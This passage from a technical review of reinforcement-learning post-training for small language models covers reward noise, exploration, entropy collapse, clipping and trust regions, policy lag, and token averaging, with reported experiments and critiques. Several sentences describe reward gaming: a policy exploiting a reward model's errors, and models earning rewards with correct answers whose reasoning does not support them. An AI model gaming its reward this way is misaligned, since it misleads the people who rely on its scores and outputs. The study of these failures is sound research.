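| Pythia-410M | 6.5; +1.36 | 16.2; −0.26 | 25.4; −1.04 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0; +0.23 | 18.8; −0.19 | 24.4; +0.02 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3; +0.72 | 12.7; 0.00 | 16.7; +0.27 |

All five gains above 0.2 came from models with a perplexity below 20, but three of the eight models below that limit didn't improve. Those three were all trained on news, where no model gained anything, and four of the five gains came from simple stories. The type of text therefore predicts the result about as well as perplexity does. Haque and colleagues say the reward must also distinguish good text from bad, which could explain the news results, but they give no threshold for this. Only three of the gains were statistically significant, and the tests accounted for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

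The 410-million-parameter model had both the largest gain and the largest loss, so model size doesn't explain the pattern either. The gains were measured with the same reward model used in training, so they may overstate any improvement in the text.

Haque and colleagues used PPO with a critic, so their results don't all apply to REINFORCE++ or GRPO. The frozen-adapter failure can happen with any method that trains adapters, and comparing the weights before and after one update will detect it. The precision problem can affect any method that uses importance ratios. These ratios should all be 1 before the first update, so large deviations point to a numerical fault. REINFORCE++ already normalises over the batch, but capping extreme values is a separate step. The perplexity rule transfers least well. Haque and colleagues leave open whether it holds for GRPO or RLOO, and perplexities aren't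 directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. With a verifier, the success rate on the actual prompts is a more direct measure.

### Detecting memorisation in a trial run

A model can raise its reward without learning the task, even when its success rate is good and the rewards are accurate. Rahman and colleagues looked for this by training on eight maths problems and recording when the training reward first came within 1 per cent of its maximum.

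| Model | Steps to near-maximum reward | Gain on MATH-500 by then, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama learned the eight problems fastest but improved least on new ones. In the noise experiments, the models that reached their maximum quickly also tended to tolerate wrong labels poorly. A fast rise is a warning sign but not proof of a problem, because the general Qwen model reached its maximum sooner than the maths version and gained slightly more.

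Rahman and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each correct answer supported its conclusion. On maths, Llama's reasoning supported the conclusion much less often than Qwen's, though Llama's answers were more varied. Reading a sample of rewarded solutions can reveal correct answers with unsupportive reasoning even when the reward curve looks healthy.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found a similar failure with REINFORCE++, though they trained only one size of model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model answered questions about what characters in stories believe. After training on one dataset of template-based stories, its accuracy on that dataset rose from 44.4 to 82.9 per cent. It scored 73.3 per cent on the simplest questions, which asked about one character's belief, and 94.2 per cent on questions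 about four nested beliefs, which it had never seen in training. A model that had learned to track beliefs should find the simplest questions easiest. On stories from a different dataset, its accuracy barely changed, from 59.2 per cent before training to 59.9 per cent after.

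## Keeping a small model exploring

A model can learn from a right answer only after it has written one. Researchers call the search for right answers exploration, but they use the word to mean entropy, pass@k, or the variety of whole solutions, such as different methods or results.

A model can score high on entropy, variety or pass@k and low on the others. Asked to multiply 17 by 24, it might word the same faulty method in a hundred ways, which gives high entropy but little variety. It might give thirty different wrong products, which gives plenty of variety but a pass@k of zero. Or it might write the same correct solution every time, which gives almost no entropy but a pass@k of 100 per cent.

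Experiments have given conflicting results on how closely entropy tracks pass@k. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on grade-school maths with 15 settings of the clipping limits. Settings with higher entropy also had higher pass@32, but entropy had no clear relation to average accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares training methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that entropy predicted neither accuracy nor pass@64. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 3-billion-parameter model still scored 61.0 per cent on MATH-500. Entropy may predict pass@k fairly well across settings of one method but poorly across methods. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the relation between entropy and performance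 also depends heavily on the task.

### How often eight answers include a right one

Of the three, pass@k is most directly linked to the learning signal. If a model solves a prompt 2 per cent of the time, the chance that eight answers include a correct one is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. The other 85 per cent of groups contain only wrong answers, so with 0-or-1 rewards they provide no learning signal under a group baseline.

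| Success rate | Answers per prompt | Groups with a right answer | Such groups in 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 15% | 19 |
| 2% | 32 | 48% | 15 |
| 10% | 8 | 57% | 73 |
| 20% | 8 | 83% | 107 |

Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 triples the share of useful groups, but each group takes four times as many answers, so a fixed budget of answers yields slightly fewer useful groups. Easier prompts help far more, if what the model learns from them carries over to the hard ones.

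The table assumes that every prompt has the same success rate. If a model instead succeeds 20 per cent of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, its average is also 2 per cent. Eight answers per prompt then include a correct one for 8 per cent of prompts, and 32 answers for only 10 per cent. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves more generally that the growth of pass@k at large k depends on how many problems have success rates near zero. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks like k^(−b). Four times as many attempts cut that share to a quarter when b is 1, but only to a half when b is 0.5.

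For prompts the model practically never solves, no practical group size is large enough. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes denser rewards, such as credit for getting closer to a target sequence or a model that scores the steps of a mathematical solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues compared three rewards for a small model that answers questions with a search engine. Rewarding only exact matches with the reference gave the worst results at every random seed, even when they measured performance by exact matches. However, Shang and colleagues found that a model given partial credit may learn only the part that is easy to get credit for.

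### How updates narrow the search

Rewarding correct answers can make a correct solution rarer. In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, the score used to compute an answer's probability rises at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's advantage. Suppose the policy writes one correct solution 20 per cent of the time, another 2 per cent of the time, and each of 78 wrong answers 1 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.22, so both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.78. The common one's score rises at a rate of 0.156 and the rare one's at 0.016, which is too slow to keep the rare one's probability from falling.

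Probabilities must add up to one, so an answer gains probability only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average, about 0.030 here. The rare solution's score rises more slowly than that, so it loses probability from the first update, even though it earns the full reward every time.

Real models share weights between answers, so the effect is less regular, but experiments suggest the same pattern. *Revisiting Entropy* traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) attributes it to the gradual loss of rare tokens that open useful lines of reasoning. Protecting those tokens let training continue for about 3,000 steps and raised accuracy by 2.66 points over the baselines.

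Wrong rewards can speed up the narrowing when they favour what the model already writes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites an approximation by Cui and colleagues for a small update without clipping:

change in entropy ∝ −Cov( log π(y), A(y) )

Entropy falls when likely answers have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the right answer 10 per cent, and 30 other wrong answers 1 per cent each. With a correct label, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is −0.04, so entropy rises slightly. If the label is instead the policy's most common wrong answer, the covariance is +0.84 and entropy falls fast. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang's runs, in which entropy was lower when the labels were the model's own mistakes than when they were correct.

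Coin-flip rewards favour no answer, so the formula predicts no change in entropy, but clipping does change it. Park and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that the upper clipping limit tends to lower entropy and the lower limit tends to raise it. With both limits set at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on random rewards.

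The result depends on one token dominating at most positions. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one token had a probability of at least 90 per cent at 78 per cent of positions before training and at 92 per cent after 360 steps. Such a token can't reach the upper limit, so the limit restricts only the less likely tokens. In a model with random initial weights, where no token dominates, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

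*Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. But accuracy often improved without clipping, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without it. Clipping therefore explains the loss of entropy better than it explains the gains from random rewards. Whether lower entropy helps seems to depend on whether the model's most likely answers are correct. When the same model trained on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version improved less than the 7B model even on the original training data.

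### Whether small models explore less

A smaller model usually solves fewer problems on the first attempt, but Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* that it explores more, which became apparent once they drew enough samples. They tested the base versions of Qwen3 on AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. The 4-billion-parameter model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one from about 32 attempts per question, and the 14-billion-parameter one at about 200.

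Xu and colleagues also measured variety over 64 attempts at each 2024 question. Distinct final answers made up 57.6 per cent of attempts for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 47.6 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one. They take this as confirmation of more varied strategies. But each question has only one right answer, so at least 36 of the small model's roughly 37 distinct answers per question were wrong, and a model that guesses more will score well on this measure.

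Pass@k is harder to inflate, but guessing can still raise it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 200 random guesses would include the right one 18 per cent of the time, and 32 guesses only 3 per cent. The crossing at 32 attempts is therefore better evidence than the one at 200. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so either crossing may still depend on a few of them.

Training groups usually have 8 or 16 answers, fewer than even 32, and at that size the larger model is still more likely to find a right one. A prompt that comes up four times in groups of 8 does get 32 attempts in total, but the policy has changed by then.

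Xu and colleagues used the small models only to generate answers for training larger ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained first on answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, then gradually switched to its own answers. It scored 23.8 per cent on AIME 2024, against 15.0 with ordinary GRPO. When they filtered the small model's answers to be no more varied than the large model's, the score fell to 14.7. The filter may also have removed rare correct answers, so the loss of variety isn't the only possible reason for the drop. Training on the small model's answers throughout brought quick gains that later reversed.

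Their explanation is that a different set of weights changes a solution consistently from start to finish, while a higher sampling temperature disturbs each token separately. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the original path, only 0.7 per cent of answers are still on it after 500 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1.5 did worsen results late in training. They attribute the small models' coherence to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. However, Qwen's developers used distillation in the final stages of training, and the pass@k curves come from the base models, which precede those stages.

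Smaller models also give more varied output in tests outside mathematics, but the variety isn't always useful. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), smaller models gave more unique answers to open-ended questions, while answer quality rose with size. Two medium-sized models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, had the best combination of variety and quality. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also found less diverse information in the output of larger models.

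Small models' answers are therefore no less varied, but they are often less likely to include a correct answer to a hard problem within one group. Xu and colleagues never trained the small models, so their results can't show whether that variety lasts when the models themselves are trained.

### A small model that stopped finishing its answers

*Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, Gupta's student project for a Stanford course, followed a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 through training on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gupta fine-tuned the model on worked examples, then trained it with RLOO for 100 steps with eight answers per prompt. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a readable but wrong one 0.1, and anything else 0.

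The share of groups without a signal stayed at about 28 per cent, even though entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.26 and the share of structurally distinct solutions in a group fell from 0.87 to 0.59. Gupta had expected the groups to become unanimous and learning to stall. At first, nearly all the groups without a signal contained only readable wrong answers; by the end, 84 per cent contained only right ones. These counts miss some groups that lacked a right answer, because a mix of 0.1 and 0 rewards also gives a signal.

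Instead, the model increasingly failed to finish its answers. The share with no readable result rose from 2 to 26 per cent. Gupta checked 2,735 of these, and 97.7 per cent ended within five tokens of the 1,024-token limit. In most of them, the model was still trying one combination after another.

Reinforcement learning doubled accuracy on single attempts, from 28.1 to 56.3 per cent. With 16 attempts, the fine-tuned model had already reached 76.0 per cent, and the trained one reached 73.9. One test problem out of 50 is worth 2 points, so training had no clear effect on the range of problems the model could solve. Gupta then tried several changes:

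| Change | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 76.0 |
| Three-number problems first, then a temperature spike | 50.8 | 74.0 |
| Penalty for unreadable answers | 49.1 | 72.0 |
| Temperature spikes when many answers were unreadable | 51.1 | 76.0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers | 52.6 | 74.0 |
| Twice the token limit, at test time only | 47.7 | 74.0 |

None of the changes helped. The penalty cut unreadable answers to 14 per cent, but the model mostly replaced them with wrong answers. Gupta tested each change only once, and two runs without changes suggested a noise level of about 5 points, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

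The model failed to solve eleven of the 50 problems in 320 attempts each, and all eleven require multiplication or division. Gupta concludes that the model can't chain such operations, which is plausible, but the scarcity of solutions may matter as much as the type of operation. Ten of the eleven problems have four numbers, and those ten had 8 valid solutions on average, compared with 111 for the four-number problems the model solved reliably.

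### Remedies and their costs

*DAPO* (2025) raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. If clipping enforced these limits exactly, a token with a probability of 1 per cent would need 22 batches to reach 50 per cent under the old upper limit and 16 under the new one. In DAPO's tests on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this change raised the AIME score from 36 to 38. The developers added their changes one after another, so the gain may depend on the order.

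Liu and colleagues found that, at 4 billion parameters, a higher limit slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy in the instruction-tuned Qwen3, but slightly hurt the base model. The base model's updates reached the limit for only about 0.3 per cent of tokens, so raising it could change little. The best value for the instruction-tuned model was 1.32, the highest they tried; at 8 billion parameters it was 1.28.

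The drawback is weaker protection against large updates. Park and colleagues removed the upper limit altogether for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Average pass@32 rose from 53.5 to 58.5 per cent with almost no change in average accuracy, but results on MATH-500 varied far more between runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes a worse case, though with random rewards and no clipping. An 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150.

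*Dynamic sampling*, another part of DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and generates more until the batch is full. Under a group baseline the discarded groups contribute nothing, so the benefit comes from their replacements. Of the changes DAPO added in sequence, this one produced the largest gain, raising the AIME score from 42 to 50. At a 2 per cent success rate, a trainer has to generate an average of 6.7 groups of eight, or 54 answers, for each group it keeps. At 20 per cent it needs only 1.2 groups. *DAPO* reports little effect on total training time, because the longest answers dominated generation time and the run needed fewer steps. Training time could increase much more for a small model that fails most prompts.

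Dynamic sampling also relies on the verifier's rewards, so one false positive can keep a group with no right answer in the batch. The 3-billion-parameter Llama experiments in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* support discarding groups whose answers all get the same reward when training with plain REINFORCE, but they don't measure how much refilling the batch helps.

Difficulty curricula avoid some of this waste by starting with prompts the model can solve. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) orders prompts by how much the meanings of a model's answers vary, from least to most. But the model can specialise in the early material. Gupta's curriculum raised accuracy by 5 points on three-number practice problems and lowered it by 6 on four-number ones. The curriculum also included a temperature spike, so the experiment can't isolate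 the effect of the ordering.

All of Gupta's runs included an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001, and entropy still fell by 36 per cent. No run set the coefficient to zero, so we can't tell how much the bonus slowed the fall. Some methods instead raise the advantages of uncertain tokens, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that this often fails to stop entropy collapse because it also strengthens the updates on those tokens.

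Prolonged training gives rare solutions more chances to appear, but it takes more computing and leaves more time for something to go wrong. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines it with a higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling to preserve entropy. Gupta's 100 training steps are too few to test prolonged training at 0.5 billion parameters.

Training can fail late, as the runs in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* show. Clip-Cov, a method that restricts updates on tokens with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage, had the best average accuracy of all the methods at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8 per cent on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Because nearly every answer failed, most updates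 contained no differences in reward that could help the model recover.

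## Limiting how far each update moves the policy

A training run can collapse even when every reward is correct. The answers in a batch come from an earlier version of the policy, and the software that generates them is usually separate from the software that trains on them. An update is reliable only while the current policy assigns those answers probabilities similar to the ones they were generated with.

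### How the two policies drift apart

Let π_gen be the policy that generated an answer, with its probabilities as the generation software computed them. The importance ratio for a token yₜ after text sₜ is

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_gen(yₜ | sₜ)

Suppose the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.50, while the training software, loaded with the same weights, gives it 0.30 before an update and 0.25 after. If the old probability comes from the generation software, the ratio of new to old is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. Many trainers instead recompute the old probability in the training software, which makes the ratio 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. If the answer was wrong, PPO's lower limit of 0.8 blocks a further penalty on the token when the ratio is 0.5 but allows it when the ratio is 0.83.

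The gap between 0.50 and 0.30 comes from differences in how the two systems compute probabilities, not from learning. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) traces such gaps to numerical precision, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and the way each system splits the work across processors. Most gaps are tiny. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), typical tokens differed by about 0.001, but a few had a probability above 0.4 during generation and about 0.01 during training. The developers blamed these tokens for collapses and filtered out the affected data. The number of affected answers also rose with entropy and gradient size, so some of the mismatch may be a symptom of a run already going wrong.

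The other source of drift is *policy lag*, the number of updates between the policy that generated an answer and the policy being trained on it. Running generation and training at the same time avoids waiting for the slowest answer but increases lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while an answer is being generated from the lag that builds up while it waits in a queue. In its experiments, allowing older answers into training slowed early learning.

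The amount of lag that makes training unstable depends on the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and sent new weights to the generator every S updates. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S, so if it is 2 × 10⁻⁶ with S = 8, it would be about 10⁻⁶ with S = 16. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. An unstable run can therefore appear stable for longer at a lower rate, and a short trial may end before it collapses.

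### Penalties that grow with the ratio

PPO's clipping has no effect when a token's advantage is negative and its probability ratio is above 1. With an advantage of −1, a ratio of 5 and a clip range of 0.2, the objective is min(−5, −1.2) = −5, and the token's gradient is five times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1. The update pushes the token back towards its old probability, but a few such tokens can dominate a batch.

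Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, replace the ratio in the objective with its logarithm. The gradient is then A ∇log π, without the factor of 5, and clipping still stops updates once they have moved the policy far enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language Qwen2.5 on maths problems without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. REINFORCE++, RLOO and GRPO all developed unstable ratios and collapsed. GRPO with the ratio capped at 3 for negative advantages stayed stable, which is good evidence that the lack of a cap contributed to the instability in this setting.

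REINFORCE++ scored 0.96 across six tests, GRPO 1.06 and CPGD 1.11, on a scale where the untrained model scores 1.00. CPGD uses both a clip and a penalty for distance from the generating policy. Removing the penalty left the score at 1.11. Removing only the clip lowered it to 0.86, and the model's answers shrank to almost nothing because it could still earn the format reward. With the clip in place, only about 1 per cent of ratios had reached the limit. Ahmadian's team had found clipping unnecessary at similarly low rates, so the share of clipped tokens is a poor guide to whether a run needs the clip.

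Very small ratios cause a different problem. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained models on answers that were up to about 1,000 updates old. With the usual limits on the ratio, clipping removed much of the signal and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the models learned fast and then collapsed. The warning sign was a ratio below 0.0001 on a token in a wrong answer. Ignoring the tokens that came after such a token helped, but ignoring the token itself did not.

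The reason is that ρₜ corrects only for the choice of the current token. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.00004, the current policy reaches the text after it one ten-thousandth as often as before, other things being equal. Yet if the next token has a ratio of 0.9, it still gets 90 per cent of the full penalty. The update therefore penalises continuations that the policy has almost stopped writing, and this also changes the text that it does write.

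Tian and colleagues therefore drop any wrong answer that contains such a token. On Qwen3-1.7B, their method averaged 29.7 over five maths tests, compared with 29.5 for ordinary GRPO on fresher answers and 25.5 for GRPO on the old ones. Training took 12.4 hours instead of 20.5. The 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 2 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same tests, which inflates all the scores a little.

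### Ratio or probability moved

The probability ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first has a ratio of 100, although its probability has changed by only about 0.01. The second has a ratio of 0.808, just inside PPO's limit, although its probability has changed by 0.19. A *trust region* is the range of policy changes within which old answers are still a reliable guide, and PPO makes it too narrow for rare tokens and too wide for common ones.

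The DPPO method limits the change in probability, |π − π_gen|, or a KL version of it. It blocks an update only if it would move the token's probability further from π_gen. The table gives the factor that multiplies the penalty on a token in a wrong answer, with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 for PPO and CPGD and 0.15 for DPPO.

| Token's probability: at generation / now | PPO | CPGD | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
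| 0.01 / 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 / 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

CPGD removes the large multiplier in the first row, and DPPO stops the large fall in the second row. The two methods address different faults, and their experiments give conflicting evidence about which fault causes collapse.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a stable method, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. The team then looked for the weakest limit that would prevent collapse. Blocking penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more was enough, and this applied to at most 0.5 per cent of updates. A threshold of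 0.8 was too loose. The 0.5 threshold also failed when they measured the fall from a recomputed probability, which is the practice that hid the problem in the example of 0.50 and 0.30.

That minimal limit doesn't cap large ratios, so they can't have been the main cause of the collapse in the 1.5-billion-parameter runs. Capping them made those runs collapse sooner. The vision-language runs used a different model, task and reward, and each explanation could be right for the setup in which it was tested. Qi's result is the closer match for a small text model.

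Loosening the limits on rare tokens also sped up learning. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 gave the best results. Removing only the lower limit sped up progress at first, but entropy then collapsed. Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with learned rewards, and it scored higher than GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They take this as success with noisy rewards, but a policy can also raise a reward model's score by exploiting its errors. The Qwen model's win rate of about 80 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate chat test, makes pure exploitation less likely, but it doesn't measure how well DPPO tolerates rewards with a known error rate.

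### Rare tokens pull on the others

DPPO treats a rare token's update as harmless when it moves little probability at that position. But all tokens share the same weights, so the update can also change probabilities at other positions. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. With equal advantages, a token with probability 0.10 has a gradient about 90 times as large as one with probability 0.99.

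In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of common tokens more than updating those common tokens directly did. In a normal update, slightly fewer than half of the common tokens in better-than-average answers became more likely, though all of them should have.

One of their remedies multiplies each advantage by απ + (1 − α), which lowers the weight of rare tokens. The other, Lopti, updates the rare tokens first and the common ones afterwards. They tested both on REINFORCE++ with the knights-and-knaves puzzles:

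| Accuracy on the puzzles, % | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 11 |
| REINFORCE++ | 23 | 56 |
| With reweighting | 34 | 67 |
| With Lopti | 29 | 72 |
| With both | 41 | 79 |

With REINFORCE++, reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points at both model sizes, but restoring the balance between tokens does not seem to explain so large a gain. The best α was 0.1, so reweighting never reduces an advantage by more than 10 per cent. The token with probability 0.10 would still have a gradient about 80 times as large as the one with probability 0.99. Yang and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, and with GRPO, values of α outside a narrow range could do worse than no reweighting. Repeated runs with different seeds would show how much of the gain is real. Lopti changes the update more substantially but doubles the number of training passes.

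These results contradict DPPO's less directly than they seem to, because a trainer could let a rare token's probability move further before blocking its updates and still give each update less weight. Neither team tried combining the two.

### FlashREINFORCE

The methods so far decide token by token, apart from Tian's. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts or rejects whole answers. Hu is also the first author of REINFORCE++, and the new paper is from NVIDIA. The method is meant for agents whose attempts take very different amounts of time. Computing a group baseline means waiting for the slowest of several attempts at the same prompt, so FlashREINFORCE generates only one answer per prompt and trains on the next B answers to finish.

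The advantage is the reward minus the batch mean, Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄, with no division by a standard deviation. To measure drift, the trainer compares each token's probability at generation, p, with its probability now, q:

d = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It averages d over the answer and drops the answer if the average exceeds a threshold δ. With mᵢ equal to 1 for the answers it keeps and 0 for the rest, and Tᵢ for the number of tokens, the update follows

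(1/B) Σᵢ mᵢ Aᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ρₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)

The trainer takes one step and discards the batch. There is no critic, clipping or reference model.

In Qi's comparison, d is about 0.009 for the token that rises to 0.01 and 0.18 for the one that falls to 0.80, so this measure ranks them as DPPO does. But averaging d over an answer can hide a large change in one token. The token in *LongCat-Next* that fell from 0.4 to 0.01 has a d of about 1.2. If no other token has drifted, a threshold of 0.001 rejects a 1,000-token answer containing it but accepts a 2,000-token one. The default that Hu and colleagues recommend, 0.05, accepts any such answer longer than about two dozen tokens. The threshold therefore detects answers that have drifted throughout, and a trainer worried about single bad tokens needs another check.

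### Why token averaging favours long failures

Because of the factor 1/Tᵢ, FlashREINFORCE averages over the tokens of each answer first and then over answers, instead of averaging over all tokens in the batch at once. The choice is one line of code, and *What Broke & Why* warns that many people don't know they are making it.

Under token averaging, answer i contributes Tᵢ tokens, each with advantage Aᵢ, so the advantages in the update add up to Σ AᵢTᵢ / Σ Tᵢ. Subtracting the batch mean makes Σ Aᵢ zero, so replacing Tᵢ with Tᵢ − T̄ in the numerator changes nothing:

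Σ AᵢTᵢ / Σ Tᵢ = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Tᵢ − T̄) / (B T̄) = Cov(R, T) / T̄

If failures tend to be longer than successes, the covariance is negative and the penalties outweigh the rewards.

Suppose a batch has four right answers of 500 tokens each and four wrong answers of 1,500 each. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The right answers supply 2,000 of the 8,000 tokens and the wrong ones 6,000. The total positive weight is therefore 0.5 × 2,000/8,000 = 0.125 and the total negative weight is 0.375, a difference of −0.25. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is −250 and the mean length is 1,000. Averaging within each answer first makes both the positive and negative weights 0.25.

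A group mean avoids the part of the imbalance that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose the model makes four attempts at each of two prompts. It gets three right on the easy prompt, using 500 tokens per attempt, and one right on the hard prompt, using 1,500. With the batch mean, the weights average −0.125 per token. With each prompt's own mean, they average zero, because all attempts at a prompt have the same length in this example. If the wrong answers to a prompt are longer than the right ones, the group mean also leaves an imbalance.

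Long answers also outweigh the rest, as *EviRover* (2026) points out in a separate derivation for agents. If seven answers have 500 tokens each and one has 8,000, the long one supplies 70 per cent of the tokens.

Giving every answer equal weight, however, biases the gradient. Plain REINFORCE adds up an answer's token terms without dividing by its length, and token averaging only rescales that sum by a number common to the batch, so on fresh answers the extra weight on failures averages out like any other effect of a baseline. If each sum is instead divided by the answer's own length, the expected update raises (R − R̄)/T rather than R. This brings back the weaker penalty on long wrong answers that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove, and *ARLArena* (2026) describes the same bias in agents.

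In practice, token averaging did more harm than averaging within answers. Hu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that was learning to solve maths problems with Python, and continued training from step 900 with each kind of averaging. After about 150 updates with token averaging, the share of answers cut off at the token limit had risen from 18.8 to 45.3 per cent, and the average length from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens. With averaging within answers, 17.2 per cent were cut off. The reward under token averaging had fallen only from 0.430 to 0.403, so the problem would have been hard to see from the reward curve alone. The covariance explains the heavier penalties but not why they lengthen answers. Stale answers or gradient noise may be part of the cause, and the test is a single pair of runs.

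Hu and colleagues suggest that token averaging made batch means unstable in earlier experiments. They may be right, but the unstable runs in *Part I* also divided by the batch's standard deviation, which FlashREINFORCE doesn't do.

With group means, the choice is less clear. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared both rules on two datasets. For Qwen3-1.7B, averaging within answers finished 1.2 and 2.7 points ahead. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, each rule did better on one dataset. The paper's own rule averages the tokens of better-than-average and worse-than-average answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers. It had the best final accuracy in three of the four comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

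### How FlashREINFORCE performed

The longest run used the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 problems as Qi's stability test, with a policy lag of about four. Over 6,000 updates, the average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose from 21.7 per cent to a peak of 33.7, and the final seven evaluations averaged 32.1. A run without the drift threshold averaged 30.2 over the same stretch. That run didn't collapse, but it stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, so a shorter comparison would have missed most of the difference.

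Giving up the group baseline barely lowered scores here. Hu and colleagues compared a batch-mean baseline, using 128 prompts with one answer each, with a group-mean baseline, using 32 prompts with four answers each. The loss and the lag were the same. Over 30 evaluations in the first 4,000 updates, the batch mean was ahead by 0.43 points on average. After update 3,000, the group mean was ahead by 0.22. Scores typically moved by 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next, so these leads are little evidence that either baseline is better.

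But the problems suited a batch mean, because the model could solve each of them between 20 and 80 per cent of the time before training. The plain form of REINFORCE++ does badly when many prompts are too hard for the model to solve, and this dataset had none of those. Training a small model on harder problems could still require the group mean.

The comparison with published results favors FlashREINFORCE only because of one test. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, FlashREINFORCE averaged 38.0 over five tests, against 36.3 for a GRPO run that used twice as many answers but half as many updates. FlashREINFORCE led by nearly 10 points on OlympiadBench, but on the other four tests it averaged 38.8 and GRPO averaged 39.1. Matching GRPO with half as many answers would still be useful.

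The gaps are wider for agents. In the Python experiment at 7 billion parameters, the model trained with GRPO stopped using the tool within about 200 steps and scored 30.3, while the one trained with FlashREINFORCE kept using it and scored 37.0. The two methods differ in baseline, loss and clipping, so one or more of these could be responsible. FlashREINFORCE needed to learn from failures. Without negative advantages, its model scored 9.8 and also stopped calling the tool.

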